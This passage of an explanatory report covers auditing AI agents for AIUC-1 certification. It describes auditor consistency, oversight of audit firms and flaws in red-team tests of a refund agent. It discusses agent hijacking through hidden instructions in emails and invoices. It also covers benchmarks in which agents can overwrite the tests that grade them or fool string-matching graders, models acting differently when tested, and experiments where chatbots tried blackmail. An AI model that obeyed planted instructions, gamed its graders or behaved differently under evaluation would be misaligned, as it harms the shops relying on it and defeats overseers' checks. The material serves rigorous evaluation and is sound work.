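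AIUC-1 splits the work between AIUC's testers and the audit firm, which lets each side do what it knows best, but the auditors still need enough engineering knowledge to review code and logs. In the ISO system, an expert can advise the team, but an auditor has to turn that advice into a finding. If the auditor doesn't understand the expert's point, the auditor may leave it out of the report.

A mixed team of auditors and testers is probably the best choice for agents. Rules about evidence and independence change slowly, so a tester can learn them once, whereas an auditor who learns to attack agents has to keep relearning. The two must work together, though. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of AI audits, describes an audit of an AI radiology system that called for a radiologist and a data scientist to sit together for hours and read every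 case the AI got wrong. Similarly, for the refund agent, an auditor, a tester and someone from the shop's fraud team would read the failed conversations together.

### Does training change what auditors find?

The best evidence comes from factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company's auditors looked for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

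The study compares audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, can't explain the results. The company assigned auditors by language and availability, and made sure each team included someone qualified to lead, so it probably didn't send its best-trained people to the worst factories.

Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 0.14 more violations, an increase of about 2%, for each extra course in practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll, that their most-trained member had taken. Nine courses instead of two would mean roughly one more violation per audit. They found no significant effect from training in a particular certification scheme or from graduate degrees. However, 87% of teams had nobody with a master's degree, so a modest benefit from graduate degrees would have been hard to detect.

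Experience also helped, but each additional year at the company added less. Other factors mattered at least as much as a course or two. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. That 8% is 0.6 of a violation, about as much as four courses would add.

These results are limited evidence about training AI auditors. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, and auditors who take more courses may be more diligent to begin with. Still, the results are a reason to spend training time on detecting specific problems as well as on the text of the standard. An equivalent of the payroll course for AI agents might teach auditors to distinguish a refund limit enforced by code from one that exists only in a prompt.

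### Unclear roles and scarce people

Research on AI auditing gives little guidance on who should do what. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 about audits that look beyond the AI model to how it works with other components, people and systems. Only 44.8% of the 58 used the word "auditor", and most of those did not give the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Nearly two-thirds (65.5%) described people in several roles sharing the audit, often without making clear who led it or was accountable for the result. Developers took part in 46.6% of the audits, which helps with access but makes it harder to keep the audit independent.

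The review's searches ended in November 2024, before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, and Davis and colleagues excluded ISO standards. Their findings therefore describe the research literature better than the work of today's accredited firms. The findings still suggest that a scheme owner can't simply copy a job description from the literature.

There seems to be no reliable public count of qualified AI auditors, so claims about the size of the shortage are guesswork. The temporary exception for team leaders and the short list of firms accredited by the Australian and New Zealand body are indirect evidence that a shortage exists. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise of financial auditing. Counting certificates would not reliably show how many auditors are qualified, because people could pass a multiple-choice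 exam without being able to break into an agent.

Scarcity makes it more important for clients to know whom a firm is sending. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to name the audit team's members and, if the client asks, describe their backgrounds, early enough for the client to object. The online shop has no such right, but it can ask the seller who audited the company and whether any of the auditors had ever tested an AI agent.

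## Keeping auditors' readings of a requirement consistent

Two competent auditors can examine the same agent and report different findings, because requirements leave room for judgement. One example is D003, AIUC-1's requirement to restrict an agent's tools. AIUC says that a seller should list the permitted tools, cap transactions, enforce rate limits and keep logs, while human approval for sensitive operations is optional.

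Suppose two auditors, Ortiz and Lee, separately audit the refund agent against D003. The payment code rejects any refund above $500, and a log records every tool call. Nothing limits the number of refunds per day. The agent can also issue store credit through another of the seller's programs.

### How Ortiz and Lee could disagree

Ortiz leaves out store credit, because the contract names only the refund agent and a different program issues the credit. Lee includes it, because a customer who talks the agent into $400 of credit has still taken $400 from the shop. Zeltser complained in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 did not define "AI agent", so the seller decided what to certify, including which tools and data flows. In July 2026 AIUC suggested definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. Its definition of "agentic system" includes tools, permissions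 and other agents, which would support Lee, but a suggestion to the Board doesn't bind AIUC-1's auditors.

The two auditors also want different evidence. Ortiz reads the configuration file, sees the $500 cap and checks 20 log entries. Lee asks the seller to attempt a $501 refund on the live system, in case a later software release has overridden the file. Both auditors could defend their choice, because AIUC accepts in its response to the Board that evidence may include configurations, logs, demonstrations or test results, depending on the control.

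Finally, Ortiz and Lee disagree about the missing daily limit. Ortiz calls it a minor gap because the shop's staff reconcile refunds every evening and would notice a spike. Lee points out that an attacker who obtained one $400 refund a minute from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. would take $192,000 before anyone looked. The label matters because, under the ISO rules, a client must correct a major nonconformity before it gets a certificate but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. AIUC suggested that financial institutions track the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, and the time needed to detect and reverse errors. If auditors had to record the same figures, Ortiz and Lee would be judging the same potential loss, even if they still disagreed about its severity.

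### Quarterly revisions and the scoping guidance

Auditors working with an older standard have years to settle how to read a requirement. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, so a reading that audit firms agreed on in spring may concern text that has changed by summer. For example, the update for the first quarter of 2026 merged E007, on recording approvals of system changes, into E004, on who is accountable for those changes. It also merged E014, on transparency reports, into E017. A firm's findings on E004 from before and after the update therefore concern different requirements.

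Certificates last a year, so two sellers can hold valid certificates based on different versions of the criteria. AIUC publishes a history of its changes and recommended to the Financial Stability Board that assurance records name the version used. Auditors' reports should also name it, so that readers can tell whether two audit firms disagreed or used different versions. Revisions can also make readings more consistent, because AIUC can fix an ambiguous sentence within months.

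AIUC's scoping guidance, published in 2026, reduces the disagreement about scope. The scoping method uses an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context to determine which requirements apply, while AIUC's evidence list marks which items are mandatory and which are supplemental. The refund agent calls tools, so its maker can't argue that a requirement about tool calls is irrelevant. Someone still has to choose which agents to certify, and Schellman says that an organisation with several usually starts with the riskiest. Scoping guidance also can't settle how many log entries Lee should read or how serious Ortiz should consider a missing daily limit.

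### Measuring agreement

A scheme owner that wants to know how often its auditors disagree can have two of them judge the same evidence independently. Suppose Ortiz and Lee each judge 100 requirements:

| | Lee passes | Lee fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Ortiz fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Ortiz and Lee agree on 85 of the 100, but both pass most requirements, so they would often agree even if they handed out their passes and fails at random. Ortiz passes 90% and Lee passes 85%, so by chance they would both pass a requirement 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 78% agreement.

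Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the auditors achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows why 0.32 is a poor result. Of the 20 requirements that at least one auditor marked as failed, both auditors marked only five as failed. Buyers care most about the failures, and the raw agreement figure of 85% hides how much the auditors disagreed about them.

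Kappa depends on the share of requirements passed as well as on how often the auditors agree. If the auditors had both passed 45 requirements and both failed 40, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70 rather than 0.32. A scheme where nearly everyone passes will therefore tend to have a low kappa even if its auditors are careful. With only 100 requirements, the estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.6, so a scheme owner would need many more paired judgements before ranking firms by kappa.

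A high kappa doesn't show that either auditor is right. If Ortiz and Lee both accept a refund limit that exists only in the system prompt, they agree perfectly and are both wrong. An auditor who notices a problem that everyone else misses will lower the kappa. Finding out who is right requires a case with a known answer.

### Evidence from New York's hiring audits

New York City has the longest public record of mandatory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

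The city prescribes this calculation, so two auditors with the same data should get the same number. The problem was that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Because of the employers' discretion, a missing audit might mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues suggest that the same discretion may explain this, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

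Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that make the tools. An exact formula for the result did little good while those involved disagreed about what to audit and who could do it. AIUC-1 has the same weakness if sellers can define their agent narrowly.

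The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) comes closer to a comparison of two reviewers. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If each of the 17 was at a different company, and they included the department's one, the two reviewers agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. That gives a kappa of about 0.06, which is barely better than chance. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful, and both teams were checking whether companies had complied with the law, not auditing the hiring tools themselves. Still, both were reading one short law, so the result is discouraging for anyone who expects 50 broader requirements to produce consistent findings.

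No audit firms seem to have published a kappa for two teams examining the same AI agent. The nearest measurement comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), in which two researchers independently scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers agreed about 85% of the time, as Ortiz and Lee did, but their kappa was about 0.67, because the developers failed most of the indicators and chance agreement was lower. The researchers were colleagues on the project that wrote the indicators, and they worked from public documents. Rival firms that read a client's code and logs will probably agree less often.

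### Guidance before the audit

The easiest way to reduce disagreement is to list the evidence that auditors should expect. For D004, the requirement for outside tests of tool calls, myctrl.tools' catalogue entry *Third-party testing of tool calls* describes the typical evidence as an evaluation report that covers the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for fixing them. An auditor who received only a letter that read "we tested the tools and found no problems" would know to ask for more. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* similarly gives auditors questions to ask about each control in a different set of AI controls, such as whether earlier audit reports influenced later audits.

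Evidence lists work best for things that are either present or absent. A report can contain every item on the list and still describe a weak test. For D004, the tester also bases the scope on a list of risks that the seller wrote under another requirement, C001. If the seller never listed repeated refunds as a risk, the tester can leave them out and the report will look complete. Ortiz might accept that report, while Lee might ask why the seller listed so few risks.

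Lists help least when a requirement concerns taste or tone. C003 covers harmful outputs, including "angry responses", but auditors could disagree about whether a curt refusal to give a refund is angry. Resilient Cyber, a practitioner's newsletter, calls AIUC-1's safety requirements "incredibly opaque and subjective", though it concedes that much of cybersecurity is too.

A graded rubric can help auditors interpret a requirement consistently by describing good and bad practice instead of just asking for a document. Kim and colleagues built one that covers each stage of an AI system's life, along with interview questions for the people involved and a report template. They applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts about it. The results suggested that assessors could use the rubric. But Kim and colleagues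 ran both trials themselves, so the trials can't show whether two outside firms would give the same system the same grade.

When a question keeps coming up, the scheme owner can issue a binding interpretation. AIUC could rule, for example, that a limit written only in the system prompt does not count as a transaction cap under D003. Every firm would then have to fail an agent that relied on such a limit, so a seller could not look for a more lenient firm. But interpretations accumulate, and each quarterly revision may make some obsolete. Sellers also learn to satisfy the exact wording, so after a ruling that every agent needs a daily refund limit, a seller might set the limit at $1 million.

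Letting one organisation decide how all auditors should interpret a requirement carries a more serious risk. If AIUC misreads a danger, all its auditors will miss it, whereas independent firms might have disagreed and exposed the mistake. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC warned that relying on a few testing methods or assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". AIUC also earns money from certification and insurance, so some of its rulings will affect its own income. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that current approaches to AI auditing standards can be actively harmful, and propose a standing board to develop the methods and keep them up to date. A board separate from AIUC would remove the conflict of interest, though it would probably decide more slowly.

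Calibration shows whether auditors understand the guidance the same way. The scheme owner sends every firm the same anonymised file, perhaps with the refund agent's configuration, 50 log entries and an interview transcript. The firms record their findings and reasons independently, then meet to compare them. If half of them excluded store credit, the scheme owner has found an unclear sentence in its standard before any seller's certificate depends on how an auditor reads it.

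The firms must commit to their findings before the discussion, or junior people will tend to follow the most confident person. Even then, a prepared file tests only part of the job, because somebody has already decided which logs to include. On a real audit, Lee might have found the store credit program only by asking what else the agent could call. Auditors also know it is an exercise, with no deadline or unhappy client to worry about.

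*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends automating audit procedures where possible and making them reproducible, so that auditors apply them consistently. It would still let auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. These aims partly conflict. A script that checks every agent for a transaction cap will give Ortiz and Lee the same answer, but it won't cover store credit unless its author thought to include it.

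### Checks on finished audits

The scheme owner can also review each report before a certificate goes out, as AIUC does. Its reviewers see reports from every firm, so they can notice that Ortiz's firm treats missing daily limits as minor while Lee's treats them as serious. They can return a report whose reasons don't support its finding. The programme office for the Flight Safety Foundation's Basic Aviation Risk Standard (BARS) checks audit reports for quality in this way. Mining companies and others use BARS to vet the aircraft operators they hire.

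A reviewer depends on what the auditor wrote down. Ortiz's report could be clear and well argued but omit store credit, and nothing in it would lead the reviewer to ask about the omission. Review may even make reports more similar than the audits they describe, because firms learn which phrases the reviewer accepts.

Sending a second team to repeat the audit tests more of the work. International Featured Standards (IFS), whose food safety standards many retailers require their suppliers to meet, runs an integrity programme that sends its own auditors to certified sites, sometimes unannounced. For AI agents, the second team should test the same version of the agent and reach its own findings before seeing the first report. If the seller has added a daily limit since Ortiz's visit, the scheme owner can't use Lee's clean finding on that point to judge Ortiz's work. A scheme can repeat only a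 small share of its audits, because repeat audits are expensive and burden the client. When the two teams disagree, at least one is wrong, so somebody senior still has to examine the evidence and decide.

Comparing firms' results statistically is cheaper and covers every firm. Suppose 20% of audits across a scheme find a gap under D003, but one firm finds none in 15 audits. If its clients were typical, this would happen by luck only about 3.5% of the time. But if ten such firms each did 15 audits, there would be a 30% chance that at least one found no gaps by luck. The firm may also attract better-prepared clients. An unusual pass rate is therefore a reason to review some of the firm's files or send a second team, but it is not enough to punish anyone.

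AIUC helps clients close their gaps before the audit firm evaluates the evidence, so almost every AIUC-1 client should pass, and final pass rates would show very little about how consistently firms read the requirements. It would be more useful to compare how many problems each firm records when it first sees the evidence, and how often it asks for more. Firms that know about the comparison could add trivial findings to look strict, so the scheme owner would also have to judge how serious the findings are.

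Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Two of the paper's many co-authors are from AIUC, although authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, according to the paper.

### How the payment card industry polices its assessors

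The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which writes the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, has been dealing with these problems for much longer than AIUC. Like AIUC, it decides which firms may audit against its standard, and it calls them Qualified Security Assessors (QSAs). The standard has a testing procedure beside each requirement, so an assessor knows whether to read a document, interview someone or inspect a system.

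That was not enough to keep the work consistent. In November 2008 the Council launched a quality programme for these firms and for the vendors that scan merchants' systems for weaknesses, according to ATM Marketplace's *PCI Security Standards Council launches quality-assurance program* (2008). PCI SSC's *QSA Remediation Statement* lists the programme's eight principles. Several concern consistency: assessors must interpret the standards appropriately for the client's systems, keep their procedures and reporting consistent, and be able to document and defend their opinions. But the list also includes upholding the client's best interest, which a lenient assessor could take as permission to pass a client in a hurry, and it doesn't mention the merchant's customers, whose card numbers are at stake.

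Bob Russo, then the Council's general manager, told SC Magazine that the Council assesses each firm every year or two. Firms submit compliance reports with confidential details removed. Reviewers look at how the reports were written and what evidence was collected, to make sure the assessors are "not rubber-stamping" their clients. This is weaker than reviewing every report before a certificate is issued, since a merchant may already have relied on a bad report by the time the Council sees it. The removed details could also include some that a reviewer needs to judge a difficult finding.

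If the work falls short, the Council can put the firm into remediation, a period in which it has to correct its practices. When Trustwave, a large assessor, was in remediation, one of its managers told Digital Transactions that it was "business as usual" and that clients would see no material effect. The publication could not establish when or why the remediation had begun. Letting a firm keep working while it improves spares clients from finding a new assessor halfway through an audit, and it makes sense if the faults are in the firm's paperwork. It is harder to justify if the firm has been passing insecure merchants, and clients can't tell which is the case unless they know why the firm is in remediation.

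A firm that doesn't improve can lose its status. Dark Reading reported that on 3 August 2011 the Council revoked both qualifications held by a firm called CSO, one for assessing merchants and service providers and one for payment software. The Council had required CSO to correct deficiencies, but CSO did not correct them to the Council's satisfaction. Russo told SC Magazine that several other companies had been through remediation and that some firms had left the programme voluntarily. A firm that resigns before the Council acts avoids public embarrassment, and its old clients may never learn whether there was a problem with their audits.

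PCI SSC can also withdraw part of a firm's status. Some firms take part in a programme for less experienced "associate" assessors. If a firm fails the programme's quality standards, PCI SSC can exclude it from the programme for at least a year without ending its right to carry out assessments. This smaller penalty is useful because a scheme owner may hesitate to expel a firm over poor training. AIUC would have more reason to hesitate, since it has only a handful of audit firms and losing one could leave many of its clients without an auditor.

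## How a technical test can go wrong

Findings about the refund agent depend partly on a technical test, so an auditor who checks all the paperwork correctly can still pass on a misleading result. Suppose a tester sends the agent 5,000 hostile prompts and reports a failure rate of 0%. To get that figure, the tester had to settle on one version of the agent, choose which harms to look for, write attacks, run them and grade the responses. Mistakes at these steps can make the agent look worse than it is, but shortcuts that save time mostly make it look better than it is.

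### Fixing the version and choosing the harms

The tester must first define "the refund agent". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment should define the whole system, including its transaction limits and the points where a human approves an action. Testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether the configured agent is under control. The tester will find fewer failures than customers could cause if the seller supplies a copy without the store credit tool, and more if the copy lacks the $500 cap in the payment code. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

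Limebear says that AIUC attacks the production system, which avoids most of the problems of testing a copy. But such a test could pay out thousands of real refunds, so some tools will probably have to be simulated or connected to dummy accounts. If a simulated payment tool rejects requests that the real one would accept, the agent will look safer than it is.

A test can also go wrong in its choice of harms. AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described how they choose them in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They keep a database of real incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and add more speculative cases from research, such as chatbots that try to blackmail users in experiments. They then sort these by type of harm and type of attack. This keeps the test realistic, but a list of incidents leaves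 out harms that nobody has noticed. For example, a shop might never discover a thief who takes many small refunds, so that harm could easily be missing.

The mix of attacks also affects the result. David Meyer of AIUC said on Security & GRC Decoded's *The Trust Gap in AI* that the company chooses a mix of scenarios it thinks represents what the agent meets in production. That suits an insurer, who wants to know how often things will go wrong in ordinary use, but it is less useful for predicting what a determined thief could do.

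A tester can lower a system's overall failure rate by adding easy prompts, even while reporting every failure. Suppose instructions hidden in an invoice work 10% of the time, while direct requests in the chat window work 0.1% of the time. If invoices make up 5% of the test, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. If they make up half of it, the rate is about 5%. A thief who knows about the invoices will use only those, and will succeed 10% of the time in either case.

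### Writing the attacks

The quality of the attacks can matter more than anything else in the test. The best demonstration is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent works with simulated tools in four settings, including an office and a bank. The agent receives an ordinary task, but the emails or files it reads contain hidden instructions to do something harmful.

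CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured them on another, so they had not simply fitted the attacks to the scored tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings.

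A tester who had used only the existing attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly robust. Stopping there is tempting because public attacks are already available, while new ones take skilled people days to write. In a later note on a competition run with Gray Swan, an AI security company, CAISI observed that models are increasingly robust to known, static attacks, and called this a key challenge for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). An old list of attacks therefore tends to understate the failure rate more with each new model.

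Reusing the seller's tests has a similar effect, since the seller has already had a chance to fix whatever they exposed. The Frontier Model Forum separates assessments that check how a developer did its own tests from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Both are useful, but only robustness assessments can reveal a weakness the seller never thought to look for.

### Running the attacks

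Many errors at this stage look like good behaviour by the agent. If the agent's host blocks the tester's account for sending strange messages, the agent will appear to resist every later attempt. If 1,000 of the 5,000 attempts time out and the tester counts them as safe, a true failure rate of 3% becomes 2.4%. The tester should remove these attempts from the total or run them again.

Earlier attempts can also distort the results. Once an attack has obtained a refund on an order, the payment system may reject further refunds on it. Later attacks on that order will then fail even if they fool the agent, so the tester has to reset the orders between attempts. If the agent's memory still holds an earlier exchange, the agent may be easier to fool or more cautious. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

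The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on how many times the tester tries it. CAISI ran attacks on five harmful tasks, and they succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once, the average rose to 80%. A customer who can open a new chat as often as they like can also keep retrying, so a test with one try per attack understates the risk.

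The choice of denominator can make an attack success rate misleading. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public challenge in which participants attacked anonymous agents through a chat interface. Gray Swan calculated each model's rate as successful attacks divided by all chats. For Llama 3.3 70B, that was 4,951 out of 76,228, or about 6.5%. This figure depends on the participants as well as the model, because every failed attempt by a beginner lowers it.

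Testers can also count an agent as failing if anybody breaks it even once. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* described a month-long exercise with 50 agents, models from ten developers and more than two million chat attempts. The attackers eventually made every agent violate its policies. An agent that fails in 6% of chats can easily have a 100% failure rate against a crowd that keeps trying.

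### Grading the responses

A grader can reach the wrong verdict by looking only at what the agent writes or at its next tool call. The refund agent might write "I can't approve that" and then issue store credit three steps later. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticises tests that grade only the next tool call, because the harmful call may come later, go through a different tool or be a side effect of something else. Grading the text alone can also produce false alarms. An agent may promise a refund that the payment code then blocks, which is an embarrassing mistake but costs the shop no money.

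Suppose the grader for the refund agent is an AI model that catches half of the real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe responses. It flags 100 of the 5,000 responses, an observed failure rate of 2%. The true rate follows from this equation:

observed rate = (true rate × share of failures caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of safe responses flagged)

With the numbers filled in, 0.02 = 0.5p + 0.005(1 − p), so p = 0.015 / 0.495, or about 3%. This means the agent actually failed about 152 times. The grader caught 76 of those failures and missed the other 76. It also raised 24 false alarms.

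Now suppose a person reviews the 100 flagged responses and removes the 24 false alarms. The reported rate falls to 1.5%, half the true rate, because the review corrects only the errors that made the agent look bad. The tester also needs to read a random sample of the responses that the grader passed. A sample of 200 would contain about three missed failures, enough to show that the grader is missing some.

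The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the tester knows what share of failures the grader catches. If the tester tried the grader on only 40 known failures and it caught 20, its real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The corrected failure rate would then lie between about 2.3% and 4.3%, before allowing for other uncertainty. The 40 examples also need to resemble the failures in the real test, because a grader that catches blatant failures may miss most of the subtle ones.

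### Faults in well-known tests

Experienced researchers make these mistakes in public benchmarks that many people use. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of AI agents and applies it to ten popular ones. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the skill being tested, and seven had graders whose verdicts did not always match what the agent had achieved. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and the developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

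The errors were often large, and some went in the opposite direction from the others:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that returns empty responses scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade their code | An agent can score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench | The grader varies the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout | Scores about 31 percentage points too high |
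| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 percentage points too low |

These benchmarks measure what agents can do, but the same faults carry over to safety tests. The τ-bench result is especially relevant because the empty agent outscored one based on GPT-4o. A refund agent that refused every request would record no failures in a safety test but would be useless to the shop. The tester should therefore also report how many legitimate refunds the agent completes.

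Zhu and colleagues also revised CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. One attack makes a database pause by running the command SLEEP. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log without checking that the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. This raised measured performance by 32.5%. A grader that searched the refund agent's messages for "refund approved" would have the same flaw.

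Even small grading errors can change how AI agents compare. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, without a correct repair. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Similar errors could mislead a buyer comparing two certified agents whose failure rates are close.

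Zhu and colleagues chose popular, open benchmarks, so their results can't show how common such faults are in private tests. Some maintainers may also have fixed the faults since 2025. But fewer outsiders look for mistakes in a private test. CAISI's staff found bugs even in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and spent several days repairing and extending the framework.

### Calculating the failure rate

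Return to the report of zero failures in 5,000 prompts, and assume for now that the grader is perfect. A true failure rate of exactly zero would explain the result, but so would a small rate and some luck. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^5,000 = 0.05

This gives p of about 0.06%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same result. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most about six times in 10,000 attempts of this kind.

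The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but they rarely are. A tester can write 50 attacks and have a program reword, translate or encode each one 100 times. If the agent resists "my late grandmother ordered this", it will probably resist the same story in French, so the tester learns less from 100 variants of one attack than from 100 different attacks.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give about as much information. If m is the number of variants of each attack and r is the correlation between their outcomes, then:

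effective sample = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 5,000 prompts therefore provide only as much information as about 163 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.06% to about 1.8%. A shop whose agent handles 10,000 hostile messages a year could then see as many as 180 failures, rather than at most six.

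More variants hardly help, as the third row of this table shows. It is much better to write more attacks:

| Test with no failures, correlation 0.3 | Total prompts | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks, 100 variants each | 5,000 | 163 | 1.8% |
| 500 attacks, 10 variants each | 5,000 | 1,351 | 0.22% |
| 50 attacks, 1,000 variants each | 50,000 | 166 | 1.8% |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The tester can't estimate it from a test in which every attack failed, and has to use a figure from earlier tests in which some attacks worked. CAISI's repeated attempts suggest that outcomes can be strongly correlated. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries. The average success rate after 25 tries was only 80%, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked easily.

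Grader error raises the bound further. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 1.8% to about 3.6%. A result of exactly zero is also a little suspicious. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses would raise about 25 false alarms in 5,000, so either somebody must have removed them or the grader flags very little.

Running more trials does not make up for weak attacks. If CAISI had run its strongest existing attack a million times, it would have measured that attack's 11% success rate very precisely but learned nothing about the attack that worked 81% of the time. The upper bound on the success rate applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and criminals can use others.

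Meyer says that AIUC runs enough prompts to achieve "statistical significance". That term normally describes whether a difference between two results could be due to chance. To judge a failure rate, a buyer instead needs its confidence bound and the number of distinct attacks it is based on. The controls in the July 2026 release of AIUC-1 call for the seller to document the scope and results of outside tests, but they set no minimum for the number of attempts or the grader's accuracy.

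Public announcements tend to give only the total number of tests. ElevenLabs wrote that 5,835 tests had confirmed its agents' robustness, but gave no failure rate. Even if the roughly 417 tests per risk category had all been independent and found no failures, the upper bound on each category's failure rate would be about 0.7%.

An overall rate also counts every failure equally. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious program, and their success rates differed widely. For the refund agent, a rude reply and a $500 payment to a thief would each count as one failure. A shop would do better to ask for a separate rate for each kind of harm, along with its likely cost.

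### Fixing the faults and testing again

AIUC usually tests an agent in several rounds. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the first round sometimes finds failure rates of up to 25% on certain kinds of attack. The seller then adds safeguards, such as a filter that checks the agent's answers against source documents, and the same rates often fall by 90%. Kvist also said that AI security is still an open research problem and that no safeguard solves everything.

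These figures come from a company that sells the certification, in an interview with a host who invested in the company. They describe the top of a range ("up to") and a frequent result ("often"), not averages. They are still plausible, because many sellers have probably never had a skilled attacker try their agent, and the first simple filter should stop a lot of crude attacks.

How much safer the agent appears after a fix depends on which attacks the tester uses in the second round. A seller who has seen the successful prompts can block those prompts, or phrases in them, without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose 50 of 200 attacks work in the first round. The seller adds a filter, the tester repeats the attacks, and only five work, so the measured failure rate falls from 25% to 2.5%. If 200 new attacks would succeed 15% of the time, the agent has improved much less than the buyer has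 been led to expect.

An agent can appear to improve by chance even if the seller changes nothing. Suppose each of the 200 attacks works a quarter of the time, so about 50 succeed in the first round. If the tester reruns only those 50 on the unchanged agent, about 12 or 13 will succeed again, and the seller will appear to have fixed three-quarters of the problems.

The tester can avoid both errors by writing new attacks that the seller hasn't seen and running them on the old and new versions of the agent. If the old version fails 24% of the time and the new one 15%, the fixes have cut the failure rate by about 38%. The tester needs to run both versions because the new attacks may be easier or harder than the first set. The tester should also repeat the old attacks to check that the known faults are gone, but report those results separately. The retest should include legitimate requests too,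 to check whether the new filter blocks honest customers.

The same problem affects AIUC's quarterly retests. Kvist says the company adds new incidents and research findings to its tests each quarter, which keeps them relevant but makes the results harder to compare. If the refund agent's failure rate rises from 2% in March to 4% in June, the agent may have got worse or the attacks may have got better. Rerunning the June attacks on the March version would show which, provided the seller had kept that version and the supplier still offered the model it used.

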